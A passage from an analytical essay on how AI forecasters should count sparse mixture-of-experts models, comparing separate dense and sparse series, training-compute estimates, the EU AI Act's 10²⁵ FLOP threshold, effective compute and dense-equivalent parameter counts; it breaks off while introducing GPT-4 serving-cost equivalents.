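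Neither rule excludes a very sparse mixture-of-experts model. Suppose a developer expanded DeepSeek-V3 to 100 trillion parameters by adding experts of the same size, and each token still used eight of them per layer. Each layer would have about 39,000 experts, and each expert would process only about 3 billion of the 14.8 trillion training tokens. Scoring the extra experts in the routers would raise the training compute to about 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still only an eighth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. This model would satisfy both rules unless the second required more than 3 billion tokens per expert.

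## The case for keeping dense and sparse models in separate series

A trend line predicts well only if its points measure the same thing. Parameter counts are roughly comparable across dense language models, but a sparse model can have far more parameters without doing more arithmetic. A line through both kinds therefore mixes the growth of models with a change in how developers build them. On this view, forecasters should leave sparse models out of size trends or plot them separately, much as Metaculus did when it opened its question on dense models only.

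### Growth rates and the parameter gap

*Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) fitted trends to 238 notable machine learning systems. To qualify, a system had to have more than 1,000 citations, be widely recognized as historically important, set a record on a relevant benchmark, or be used in an important setting such as a major search engine. About four-fifths of the systems date from after 2010.

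Until 2018, model size grew by about 26 per cent a year (0.1 orders of magnitude). A single line fitted to the systems from 2018 to 2022 rises roughly eightfold a year (0.9 orders of magnitude), but it explains only 31 per cent of the variation in size on a logarithmic scale. The researchers thought the data were better described as two groups separated by a nearly empty range, which they called the parameter gap. Models below 20 billion parameters grew about threefold a year, while those above 70 billion showed no identifiable trend.

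They suspected two causes for the gap. Training a model above about 20 billion parameters meant splitting it across several computers, which required extra engineering and made medium-sized models poor value. GPT-3 was also ten times as large as any earlier language model, so anyone who wanted to beat it had to build a model of similar size. In their simulations, a gap this wide appeared among language models by chance only 2 per cent of the time. But they warned that dividing so few systems into groups risked overfitting, or mistaking chance patterns for trends.

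Two of the paper's footnotes support keeping sparse models separate. Only 12 of the 71 language models in the dataset were above the gap, and these seemed to get smaller over time. Villalobos and colleagues suspected that GShard and Switch Transformer, two early sparse models from Google, caused this apparent decline, and reported that the line "looks completely flat" without them. The other footnote is about a chart of training compute against model size, in which the language models after GPT-3 form a low-compute cluster and a high-compute one. They left mixture-of-experts models out of this chart because their "scaling properties are very different from dense models".

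Switch would have made that chart confusing because its total parameter count puts it among the largest models, but Gwern's rough guess of its active parameters would put it at the bottom edge of the gap.

Besides sparse models, the researchers also set apart a large version of Word2Vec. They treated it as an outlier in the 2018 trend because it is a table of word embeddings and "has very different characteristics" from most other systems. Both decisions seem reasonable, but analysts who remove points after seeing the chart can end up removing those that don't fit a neat line. A rule that states in advance which architectures belong in the series would avoid this.

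### How two models can tilt a line

In a small group, two models can change the trend a lot, as a made-up example shows. Suppose ten dense models, each with 200 billion parameters, come out at even intervals over two years. A line fitted to their sizes is flat. If we add two sparse models with 2 trillion parameters each, one at the start and one six months later, a least-squares line through the logarithms of all twelve sizes falls by 0.29 orders of magnitude a year. Models then appear to lose almost half their size every year, even though no dense model has shrunk.

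If the two sparse models come out at 18 and 24 months instead, the same method shows sizes nearly doubling every year, so the direction of the trend depends entirely on when those two models are released. They would matter much less in a larger sample. With 100 dense models instead of ten, the two early sparse models would produce an apparent decline of only 9 per cent a year.

In the online discussion of Epoch AI's 2021 dataset, a reader asked for a version of the graph without mixture-of-experts models, to see the trend for dense models. Another suggestion was to plot only record-setting models, since forecasters often want to know how large the largest model will be. One of the dataset's creators replied that a single early outlier can completely change a trend line fitted only to record-setting models.

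Sparse models cause even more trouble in a chart of record parameter counts. Switch has more than a trillion parameters, so later dense models with fewer, such as Nvidia's 530-billion-parameter model and Llama 3.1 405B, don't appear at all.

Removing GShard and Switch had a modest effect. The apparent decline among the large language models was already statistically insignificant, so the correction turned a weak downward trend into no trend. For all 27 systems above the gap, including those that weren't language models, the paper gives a slope of zero, and Villalobos and colleagues' summary on Epoch AI's website gives −0.1. The difference is unimportant given the uncertainty range of −0.4 to 0.2.

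The flat line was a good forecast for dense models, since Llama 3.1 405B was no larger than Nvidia's 530-billion-parameter model of early 2022. If dense models had grown from that size at the single-trend rate of 0.9 orders of magnitude a year, the largest would have reached about 94 trillion parameters by the time Llama came out. However, most of the gain in accuracy came from separating large models from small ones. A forecaster who made that split but kept the sparse models GShard and Switch would have expected models to shrink slightly, and that forecast would also have been far closer to Llama's actual size than 94 trillion.

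### The frontier moves to sparse models

A series of dense models can be consistent and still stop covering the most capable models. According to ByteByteGo's newsletter article *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape*, every major open model released at the frontier in 2025 and 2026 uses a mixture of experts. daily.dev's *Best of Hugging Face January 2026* (2026) summarises an article that describes the design as the default choice for Chinese open models.

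Some developers still release dense models. The American institute Ai2 released Olmo 3 as dense models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. But Interconnects, a newsletter whose writers include an Ai2 researcher, says that the industry has moved to mixture-of-experts models for peak performance and that Ai2 will follow. A dense-only series that went from Llama 3.1 405B to Olmo 3 32B would show a twelvefold fall in size, while theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, puts the largest Chinese open release of January to July 2026 at 2.78 trillion parameters.

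It is hard to tell how many new models are dense and how many are sparse. Epoch AI's database now has 3,731 models and gives a parameter count for 2,377 of them, but its guide to the data lists no field for active parameters or sparsity, so anyone who wants separate series has to sort the models by hand. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its methods, counts every layer in full towards a model's parameters but only the active experts towards a sparse model's compute. A forecaster could therefore get a rough active count by dividing the compute by six times the number of training tokens. This works only where the database gives both figures, and just 38 per cent of the models have one for compute.

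Download data give some indication of the shift toward sparse models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025 from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. It found that the use of mixture-of-experts architectures rose sevenfold and the average size of downloaded models rose 17-fold. These figures cover downloads rather than releases, and sparse models could still be in the minority if their use started from a low level.

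The two increases also overlap. For most models, Longpre and colleagues estimated the parameter count from the size of the files, which contain all the experts. Some of the 17-fold growth may therefore come from the switch to sparse models. Measuring how much would require separate series for dense and sparse models, which most databases don't offer.

Charts of new releases also often combine dense and sparse models. *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) plots models of 0.56 billion to 952 billion parameters released on Hugging Face from mid-June to mid-July 2026, and places sparse models by their total parameter count. The chart helps someone choose a download, but a growth rate fitted to the same points would be much harder to interpret.

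### Differences among sparse models

A separate series for sparse models would still combine very different designs. According to Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, Mixtral 8x22B, an open model that Mistral released in 2024, has 141 billion total and 39 billion active parameters, so its sparsity ratio is 3.6. leerob's *Mixture of Experts* reports that Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 1.04 trillion total and about 32 billion active parameters, so its ratio is about 32. Kimi K2 is more than seven times as large as Mixtral by total parameters but slightly smaller by active ones. Plotting dense and sparse models together causes the same problem.

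*MoE Model Sparsity*, an online collection of model data, defines the ratio in two ways, one based on parameters and the other on experts. The table below uses both definitions, dividing total by active, for DeepSeek's two large models and for three smaller models whose dimensions appear in *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026).

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Ratio by parameters | Ratio by experts |
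|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.9 billion | 3.6 billion | 5.8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 15.7 billion | 2.4 billion | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion | 9.2 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 18 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 | 55 |

Some models don't have a single ratio of total to active parameters. LongCat Flash, from the Chinese company Meituan, includes 256 experts that return a token's vector unchanged. Tokens sent to these experts need less arithmetic, so the active count varies from token to token. The smaller LongCat Flash Lite keeps about 31 billion of its 68.5 billion parameters in a lookup table for short sequences of tokens, so a high ratio can come partly from a table like those in recommender models.

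### Grouping by sparsity ratio

Supporters of separate series can reply that forecasters should divide sparse models further and compare only those with similar sparsity ratios. If the ratio is constant, total and active parameters grow at the same rate, so forecasters can plot either count and find the same growth rate. There is also evidence that the ratio is related to performance. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, found that at a fixed compute budget, models with more total parameters and proportionally greater sparsity consistently did better in pretraining.

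Open models are often easy to sort into dense and sparse. Raschka explains in *mixture of experts* that a name such as 235B-A22B gives the approximate total and active parameter counts, 235 billion and 22 billion. Thompson, who keeps a large public table of models, now lists both. For closed models, even the total may be a guess. Thompson quotes Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, who estimated that OpenAI's o1 has about 200 billion parameters but said the figure could easily be off by a factor of two.

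The grouping works less well on controlled designs. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), a study of how models overfit to repeated training data, includes three sparse models of different sizes, each with 64 experts per layer, of which each token uses four. Measured by experts, the total-to-active ratio is 16 for all three. Measured by parameters, it is 3.0, 4.8 and 8.5 from smallest to largest, because experts make up a larger share of a larger model. Grouping by parameters would therefore split three versions of one design into different series because of their size. Grouping by experts would keep them together, but total and active parameters would then grow at different rates within the group, so the mathematical advantage would be lost.

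The same study also has pairs of models that no ratio of parameter counts could distinguish. In one pair, both models have 82 million active and 418 million total parameters, but one uses two of 64 experts for each token, and the other uses four of 128 experts that are half the size. The size of the experts can affect performance. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) cites earlier work by DeepSeek in which dividing a model into smaller experts improved its results.

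A bigger difficulty for forecasting is that the ratio has risen over time, so each group covers only a few years and a few models. DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large 3 and Mistral Large 4 have similar ratios, and total parameters rose by about half from the first to the last, over two years. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both have ratios of about 33, and their totals also differ by about half, but they came out less than a year apart. Three models in one group and two in the other are too few to show whether very sparse models grow faster. One unusual release could reverse the result, as in the made-up example with twelve models.

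Holding the sparsity ratio constant also removes much of the growth that a forecaster may want to predict. Between DeepSeek-V3 and V4-Pro, total parameters increased 2.4-fold, while active parameters increased only 1.3-fold and the sparsity ratio increased 1.8-fold. To predict the total size of the largest model in 2030, a forecaster would therefore have to predict how sparse it will be, and a series with a fixed ratio can't show how sparsity is changing.

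## The case for counting computation instead of parameters

DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about three times as much computation to train as DeepSeek-V3. Supporters of counting computation would plot that increase and leave out the growth in parameters. An operation is the same in a dense and a sparse model, and an expert that is inactive for a token adds nothing to the count. Forecasters can therefore put both architectures on one chart without deciding how much to count inactive parameters. Gwern proposed plotting FLOP for the same reason.

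Training compute is also tied to spending. The projections in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) start from what a developer spends on chips, how many operations per second a dollar buys, and how long the training run lasts. Because operations cost money, the count is hard to inflate. Persia was tested with 100 trillion parameters, but one pass over the test's 44 million records would take about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, a billionth of DeepSeek-V3's training compute. The 1,400 merged copies of Llama 2 that a Manifold trader asked about have 98 trillion parameters, but they all come from one training run of roughly 8 × 10²³ FLOP.

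FLOP are a better guide to the cost of training a model than to the cost of running it. Epoch AI notes that a sparse model is cheaper to run than a dense model with the same total parameter count, but more expensive than one with the same active parameter count.

### Estimating the compute of a sparse model

Few developers publish their training compute, so most figures in forecasts are estimates. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it knows the architecture and the amount of data. For a sparse language model, this amounts to multiplying six by the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens. Looking up a word embedding counts as zero operations, so the embedding tables that inflate some parameter counts don't add to the estimate.

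The other method uses hardware time:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, so utilisation is typically 30 to 50 per cent in large runs, according to Epoch AI. In its worked example, OpenAI's ImageGPT took 2,500 chip-days on chips with a peak of 125 trillion operations per second. At 30 per cent utilisation, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

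DeepSeek-V3 shows how far estimates for one sparse model can diverge. Its pretraining took 2.66 million hours on chips with a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second in the usual 16-bit format. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format, for which the peak is twice as high.

| Method | Assumption | Estimate for DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting operations | 37 billion active parameters | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
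| Hardware time | 30–50% of the 16-bit peak | 2.8–4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Hardware time | 30–50% of the 8-bit peak | 5.7–9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Rule of six, misapplied | 671 billion total parameters | 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The operation count implies that DeepSeek used about 35 per cent of its chips' peak 16-bit throughput, or 17 per cent of their peak 8-bit throughput. An analyst who knew only the chip hours and the number format, and assumed typical utilisation, would overestimate the compute by a factor of two or three. Using total parameters in the rule of six would overestimate it by a factor of 18.

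Routing affects operation counts and chip-hour estimates differently. A commenter on Epoch AI's original guide, *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, suggested that it should consider mixture-of-experts gating, which changes the compute for both training and use. Routers add little arithmetic. In DeepSeek-V3, they have about 106 million parameters, 0.3 per cent of the active total. Sending tokens to experts on other chips and collecting the results takes much longer but involves almost no FLOP. An operation count leaves this time out, while an estimate from chip hours includes it unless the analyst lowers the utilisation to match. Meta's figures for Llama 3.1 405B imply that it ran at 38 to 43 per cent of the same 16-bit peak, so the difference in utilisation between it and DeepSeek-V3 is modest.

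The computation used in reinforcement learning after pretraining is harder to estimate. The model generates many answers, and the developer trains it on those that score well. Generating a token takes a forward pass, or 2 FLOP per active parameter, and training on it takes another 6. If the model generates ten answers for each one used in training, every token used takes 10 × 2 + 6 = 26 FLOP per active parameter, over four times what the rule of six gives. Developers rarely say how much text their models generated. Estimates from chip hours are also unreliable, because chips generating text often wait for memory, particularly with sparse models, so a utilisation figure taken from pretraining would be too high. This stage took little of DeepSeek-V3's chip time, but it could be a large part of the total for models trained heavily to reason.

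For closed models with almost no published details, Epoch AI can estimate training compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve of scores against compute for models whose compute it knows, then reads off the compute that would produce the closed model's scores. This method can overestimate the compute of sparse models, which partly defeats the purpose of counting compute. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B have almost the same MMLU score, so an analyst with only that score and a curve fitted to Llama models would estimate DeepSeek-V3's training compute at around 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than eleven times the real figure. Epoch AI reduces the problem by choosing reference models of similar efficiency, and it warns researchers not to use such estimates to study how benchmark scores depend on compute.

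It also labels its estimates by reliability. The 90 per cent range is a factor of 3 either way for "confident" estimates, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones such as GPT-4's. A speculative compute figure can therefore be off by about as much as the gap between total and active parameters in DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### Forecasts stated in FLOP

In September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative opened *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model*, a question on whether anyone will train a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027, with separate answers for American and other developers. The largest known model at the time, xAI's Grok 4, took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, half the threshold.

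The criteria contain no condition about architecture and don't need one. A sparse model qualifies if its training used enough operations, however many parameters it stores. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have needed about 100 times its training compute to qualify. Developers could reach the threshold in the 100-trillion-parameter question by adding idle experts, but they couldn't reach this one that way, because idle experts add parameters without adding training operations.

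Counting computation still leaves uncertainty in the estimates. A developer's own statement decides the result, and if there is none, the RAND Forecasting Initiative uses Epoch AI's figure regardless of its confidence label. An estimate of exactly 10²⁷ FLOP could settle the question even if the plausible range ran from 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁸. If Epoch AI had inferred the figure from benchmark scores, an unusually efficient sparse model might pass a compute threshold because it performed well, even if its training used less computation than the threshold. The criteria also don't specify whether text generated during reinforcement learning counts, so two developers with identical runs could report different totals.

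Other forecasts predict how many models will cross a threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, first project the total computation AI will use, with median growth of 4.1-fold a year. For 2025 and 2026 they assign 40 per cent of it to training released models, and for the next two years 30 per cent. They then divide this share among large and small training runs in the proportions seen in Epoch AI's data for 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, runs within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for about 90 per cent of training compute.

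Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10²⁶, with a median of 81. They often write "model size" when they mean training compute, which could mislead a reader who is used to counting parameters.

Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030 in its median scenario. Its conservative and aggressive scenarios put the 2030 count at 61 and 528. If the median count grew at a constant percentage rate between those dates, it would be about 120 at the end of 2028, inside Kumar and Manning's range. The agreement is encouraging, but the two projections aren't independent because they draw on the same database.

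Neither Epoch AI's six inputs nor Kumar and Manning's assumptions about spending and its distribution concern architecture. Ignoring architecture works for a regulator who wants to know how many developers will have to file paperwork, but it works less well for predicting how many models will have some dangerous ability. If sparse training halved the compute needed for a given level of performance, a sparse model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be as capable as a dense one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. If all models were sparse, about 100 would then reach that level rather than 81, based on interpolation between Kumar and Manning's two medians.

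### The European Union's threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of such models must evaluate them, report serious incidents and protect them against theft and attack. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count this computation. They aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

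The Commission's general method is to multiply the number of passes during training by the operations in each pass. It also gives the rule of six, where P is the total number of parameters, but only for "some dense large language models". The annex on training compute has no formula for mixture-of-experts models. Counting these models by their active parameters is therefore an inference, but a safe one, because the layer never performs the operations of the experts it skips.

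Whether the formula uses active or total parameters determines which side of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold current models such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro fall on. DeepSeek-V3 used 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by active parameters, a third of the threshold. Mistakenly using total parameters would give 6.0 × 10²⁵, six times the threshold. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the rule of six gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP with active parameters, just 3 per cent below the threshold, and 3.2 × 10²⁶ with total parameters.

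Whether V4-Pro crosses the European Commission's threshold depends on how much computation DeepSeek used beyond pretraining. The Commission counts fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, including data the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count. V4-Pro would cross the threshold if these additions reached 3 per cent of pretraining computation, and they probably do. The Commission accepts any estimate the developer believes is accurate within 30 per cent, so DeepSeek could honestly report a figure on either side of the threshold.

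Some developers build a sparse model by copying the feed-forward part of a trained dense model into every expert and then continuing training. The Commission requires them to include the compute that went into the original weights, so they can't start the count at zero after the conversion. But a developer who uses a large model to teach a smaller one doesn't have to include the compute that trained the large model.

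The Commission also uses compute to decide whether a model is general-purpose. One of the Act's recitals mentions models with at least a billion parameters, and the Commission turns this into an indicative threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models that generate language, images or video. The two tests can lead to different classifications of a small sparse model. A model with one billion total and 100 million active parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens, would have enough parameters for the recital but use only about 2 × 10²² FLOP, a fifth of the Commission's threshold.

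The guidelines call compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". The Act lets the Commission designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk on other grounds, so a very efficient sparse model isn't necessarily exempt.

### From the brain's computation to a parameter count

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a draft report from Open Philanthropy, is the best-known forecast built on training compute. It estimates how much computation training transformative AI would take, and when someone could afford it. Transformative AI here means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra puts the most weight on hypotheses in which such a model runs on roughly as much computation as a human brain.

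Her central estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She multiplies this by ten because present-day designs seem less sophisticated than the brain, which gives 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, the time in which the model processes as much data as a person does in one second. To convert this to a parameter count, she observes that typical neural networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter in a forward pass and assumes 0.1 to 10 passes per second. These ranges imply between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. She settles on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which gives about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than her figure for the brain's synapses.

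The parameter count matters because larger models need more data. Her formula is:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP per subjective second, and a model with P parameters needs K × P^α training samples. H, the effective horizon length, is how many subjective seconds of experience it takes to learn from one sample. It could be anything from a second to several years, which is the main reason her median estimates range from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP.

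The step from F to P doesn't hold for a sparse model. Cotra acknowledges that the ratio is only a rough empirical relationship and names the sparse model GShard as an exception. She also says she started from computation because it is easier to compare across architectures. She doesn't work out in this passage how sparsity would change her estimate, so what follows is inference.

For the same architecture, the forecast of the compute needed to train transformative AI depends on what the forecaster holds constant. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a sparsity ratio of 33, meaning 33 total parameters for each active one. If a model with that ratio still runs on 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second and P means active parameters, the forecast doesn't change. If P means total parameters, it rises 33-fold and the model needs more data. With α set to 0.8 for illustration, training compute becomes 16 times as large.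 A forecaster could instead hold total parameters at 3 × 10¹⁴ because that figure resembles the number of synapses. F and training compute would then both fall 33-fold.

The version with active parameters seems the most sensible because it keeps the relationship between arithmetic and data that Cotra took from dense models. The brain analogy gives some support to holding the total constant, though. Cotra cites 0.1 to 2 firings per second for a synapse. At five tokens per second, a dense model uses each parameter five times a second, which is above that range, while a routed expert in DeepSeek-V3 runs about once every six seconds, which is within it. But developers can choose how many tokens a model processes per second, so this comparison is weak evidence.

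Cotra also expected researchers to raise the number of FLOP per parameter if they could, since models with fewer parameters would need less data. Developers of sparse models have instead lowered it. A dense language model performs about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro performs about 0.06 per total parameter, well below the bottom of her range. Her estimate of the computation needed could still be right, but the parameter count she derived from it no longer follows.

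### More capability per FLOP

The main objection to counting compute is that a FLOP in one model may achieve more than a FLOP in another. If a sparse model learns more from the same computation, counting it the same as a dense model with equal training compute understates its capability. The comparison of DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3.1 405B suggests the effect can be large, even if sparsity explains only part of that result.

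Those who count compute reply that the gain is real but should be counted separately, as algorithmic progress. A model's effective compute is its physical compute multiplied by its efficiency relative to a reference method. Taking dense training as the reference, if a sparse model needs half as much compute as a dense one to reach the same loss, 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of sparse training equals 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute.

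The approach predates the current sparse models. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) argued that even a simple model of progress should consider both hardware and algorithms. It cited earlier work by Katja Grace on chess, Go and other problems, in which better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100 per cent as much as better hardware. Effective compute has since become a standard way to judge Cotra's forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that John Crox compared her assumptions with Epoch AI's later data and found that she had underestimated the annual growth of effective compute.

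It is less clear how much of that growth comes from sparsity. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models, changed one component at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes cut the compute needed by less than half. They also compared transformers, the design behind current language models, with older LSTM networks. The LSTMs needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformers to reach a high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one, so the transformers' advantage grew with scale.

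Extrapolating to 2023 budgets, Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 3,360-fold total gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of this came from switching to transformers and from better balancing model size and data. They attributed at most a factor of two to mixture-of-experts models.

The researchers didn't test their twofold estimate of the gain from mixture-of-experts, because routing is hard to get working properly in very small models. They took it from earlier studies, some of which found less than a twofold gain, while one that found more hadn't compared models at equal compute. Their analysis also ends in 2023, before DeepSeek-V3, and they note that newer ways of choosing the number of experts might bring gains that depend on scale. Twofold is therefore a cautious reading of the older literature and weak evidence about the gain in a model with hundreds of experts per layer. Their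 estimate of the total gain from all sources is also uncertain. Their transformers had at most 29 million parameters, and changing the measured difference in scaling between transformers and LSTMs by 25 per cent moves the total anywhere from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold.

### Counting the gain twice, or not at all

Effective compute works only if the forecaster knows whether the algorithmic trend already includes sparse models. Suppose the largest model today is dense and took 10²⁵ FLOP to train. In two years, developers will use ten times as much compute and will have switched to sparse models, which double training efficiency. Other improvements will triple it. If these gains multiply, the correct effective compute, relative to today's dense training, is 10²⁶ × 2 × 3 = 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

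| What the forecaster does | Effective compute in two years |
|---|---|
| Counts physical compute only | 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Applies a threefold trend measured on dense models | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Applies a sixfold trend measured on all models | 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Applies the sixfold trend, then doubles it for sparsity | 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

The forecaster who uses the dense trend misses the gain from sparsity, and the one who doubles the sixfold trend counts it twice. Both mistakes are easy to make by accident. For example, someone may adjust a published rate of algorithmic progress because the next model will be sparse, without checking whether the rate came from data that included sparse models. If it did, the adjustment counts the gain twice, as does replacing a sparse model's compute with that of an equivalent dense model before applying the rate.

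In this example, effective compute grows 60-fold in two years, so a factor of two shifts the forecast date by about four months, which is small compared with the uncertainty in most AI timelines. If sparse models were ten times as efficient as dense ones, the same mistake would shift the date by almost ten months, so how much the error matters depends on the compute multiplier.

A forecaster who gets 6 × 10²⁶ can still go wrong by extending the trend, because the sixfold gain includes a switch from dense to sparse models that developers can make only once. If they spend ten times more again over the next two years and other improvements continue at the same pace, effective compute will grow 30-fold, while the old trend implies 60-fold. Rising sparsity ratios might supply some of the missing factor of two, but a forecaster would need separate evidence for that.

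Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this problem with a hypothetical series of ever-larger sparse transformers, whose efficiency they measure against two references. Compared with LSTMs, the series improves by about 63 per cent a year, because the gap between transformers and LSTMs widens as budgets grow. Compared with dense transformers, its advantage stays constant at twofold, so it improves by 0 per cent a year. Because the models are the same in both calculations, forecasters should state which reference they use when they project effective compute for sparse models, and they can't apply a rate measured against LSTMs to a dense transformer.

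Efficiency gains also may not multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains from their experiments, they got a 21.7-fold improvement, but a model with all the improvements together was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. They didn't include a sparse model in this test. If sparsity overlaps with other improvements in the same way, multiplying a dense trend by a full factor of two would overstate effective compute even without double counting.

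## The case for converting sparse models to a dense equivalent

Supporters of converting sparse models to a dense equivalent argue that neither total nor active parameters alone predict performance. They would count each sparse model by its dense equivalent, which is the size of the dense model that matches it on a stated measure, such as loss. Forecasters can use this to adjust a model's size, much as effective compute adjusts the computation in a training run for efficiency.

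The sparse model DeepSeek-V3 and the dense model Llama 3.1 405B performed about equally well on broad measures, so a chart could show DeepSeek-V3 next to Llama, as a dense model of somewhat under 405 billion parameters. Forecasters could then extend the trends they had fitted to dense models without dropping the sparse ones or starting a new series. But they would need a conversion that also works for models nobody has built yet.

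### The effective parameter count

Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, derived such a conversion from 168 models: six dense models of different sizes and 162 sparse versions of them. For each size, they trained versions with 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 experts, using three routing methods for each expert count. In the sparse models, a set of experts replaced every second feed-forward layer, and each token went to one expert per set. Every model trained on 130 billion tokens.

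The three routing methods choose experts differently. In S-BASE, a trained router scores the experts, and a balancing step then spreads the tokens evenly among them. HASH divides the token's ID number by the number of experts and uses the remainder to choose one, so it has no trained router. RL-R trains the router by reinforcement learning, rewarding choices that lead to better predictions. Sparse models beat dense ones of the same active size with all three methods, and S-BASE did best.

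The researchers then fitted this law to the losses, with logarithms to base 10:

log L = a log N + b log Ê + c log N log Ê + d

L is the loss, N is the number of active parameters, and Ê is an adjusted number of experts. For S-BASE, a is −0.082, b is −0.108, c is 0.009 and d is 1.104. Because a and b are negative, the loss falls as the model grows and as it gains experts. Adding experts helps larger models less, because c is positive. With these values, a tenfold increase in Ê lowers the loss by about 10 per cent at 5 million active parameters, 6 per cent at 1 billion and 2 per cent at 100 billion.

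Clark and colleagues first tried a law without the c term. Its predictions were off by more than 0.2 for some losses, mainly because it overestimated how well large models with many experts would perform. Adding the term cut the typical error on models left out of the fit by a quarter for S-BASE, and by more for the other two methods.

The adjusted number of experts comes from a saturating transform, a formula that makes the benefit level off:

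1/Ê = 1/(E − 1 + 1/(1/E_start − 1/E_max)) + 1/E_max

E is the actual number of experts, and Ê is the transformed number. For S-BASE, E_start is 1.847 and E_max is 314.5. A dense model, with E equal to 1, has an Ê of 1.8. Ê rises to 91 with 128 experts and 195 with 512, and it can never exceed 314.5. The transform improved the fit only slightly, but it limits the predicted gain from adding experts to a model of a given size.

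The effective parameter count, N̄, is the size of the dense model that has the same predicted loss. Writing the law once for the dense model and once for the sparse one, and setting the two losses equal, gives:

(a + c log E_start) log N̄ + b log E_start = (a + c log Ê) log N + b log Ê

If we write α(x) for a + c log x, the solution is:

N̄ = N^(α(Ê)/α(E_start)) × (Ê/E_start)^(b/α(E_start))

For 128 experts, α(Ê) is −0.0644 and α(E_start) is −0.0796, so the exponent on N is 0.808. The second factor is 49.5 to the power of 1.357, or about 199. The conversion is then N̄ ≈ 199 × N^0.808.

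| Active parameters | Effective parameter count with 128 experts | Gain over active |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 52 million | 10.4-fold |
| 1 billion | 3.8 billion | 3.8-fold |
| 10 billion | 24 billion | 2.4-fold |
| 100 billion | 155 billion | 1.6-fold |

Clark and colleagues themselves give 55 million for the smallest model, and the difference is probably due to rounding in the published coefficients.

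The last two rows extrapolate beyond their experiments. In a standard transformer, about a third of the dense model's parameters are in the parts that this design turns into experts, so with 128 experts the total is about 43 times the active count. A model with 10 billion active parameters would have about 430 billion in total, while the largest model they trained had about 200 billion. Extrapolating the law further gives a limit of 937 billion active parameters, at which experts stop helping, but later scaling laws cast doubt on that limit.

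The researchers also restated the law in terms of arithmetic per token and total parameters, so that the conversion could apply to other designs. They then trained versions that sent each token to one, two or four experts, and versions with experts in a quarter, half or all of the feed-forward layers. One set of coefficients fitted nearly all of these models, with a slight deviation when only a quarter of the layers had experts. This suggests that a forecaster who knows the active and total parameter counts has most of what the formula needs, at least for models trained in a similar way.

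### Equivalents by serving cost

A forecaster who wants to infer a closed model's size from its price or speed needs a different kind of equivalent. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI calculated several for GPT-4, which reportedly has 1.8 trillion parameters, with 16 experts per layer and two used for each token. OpenAI has not confirmed these figures. Each row below gives the size of the dense model that would match GPT-4 on one part of the cost.

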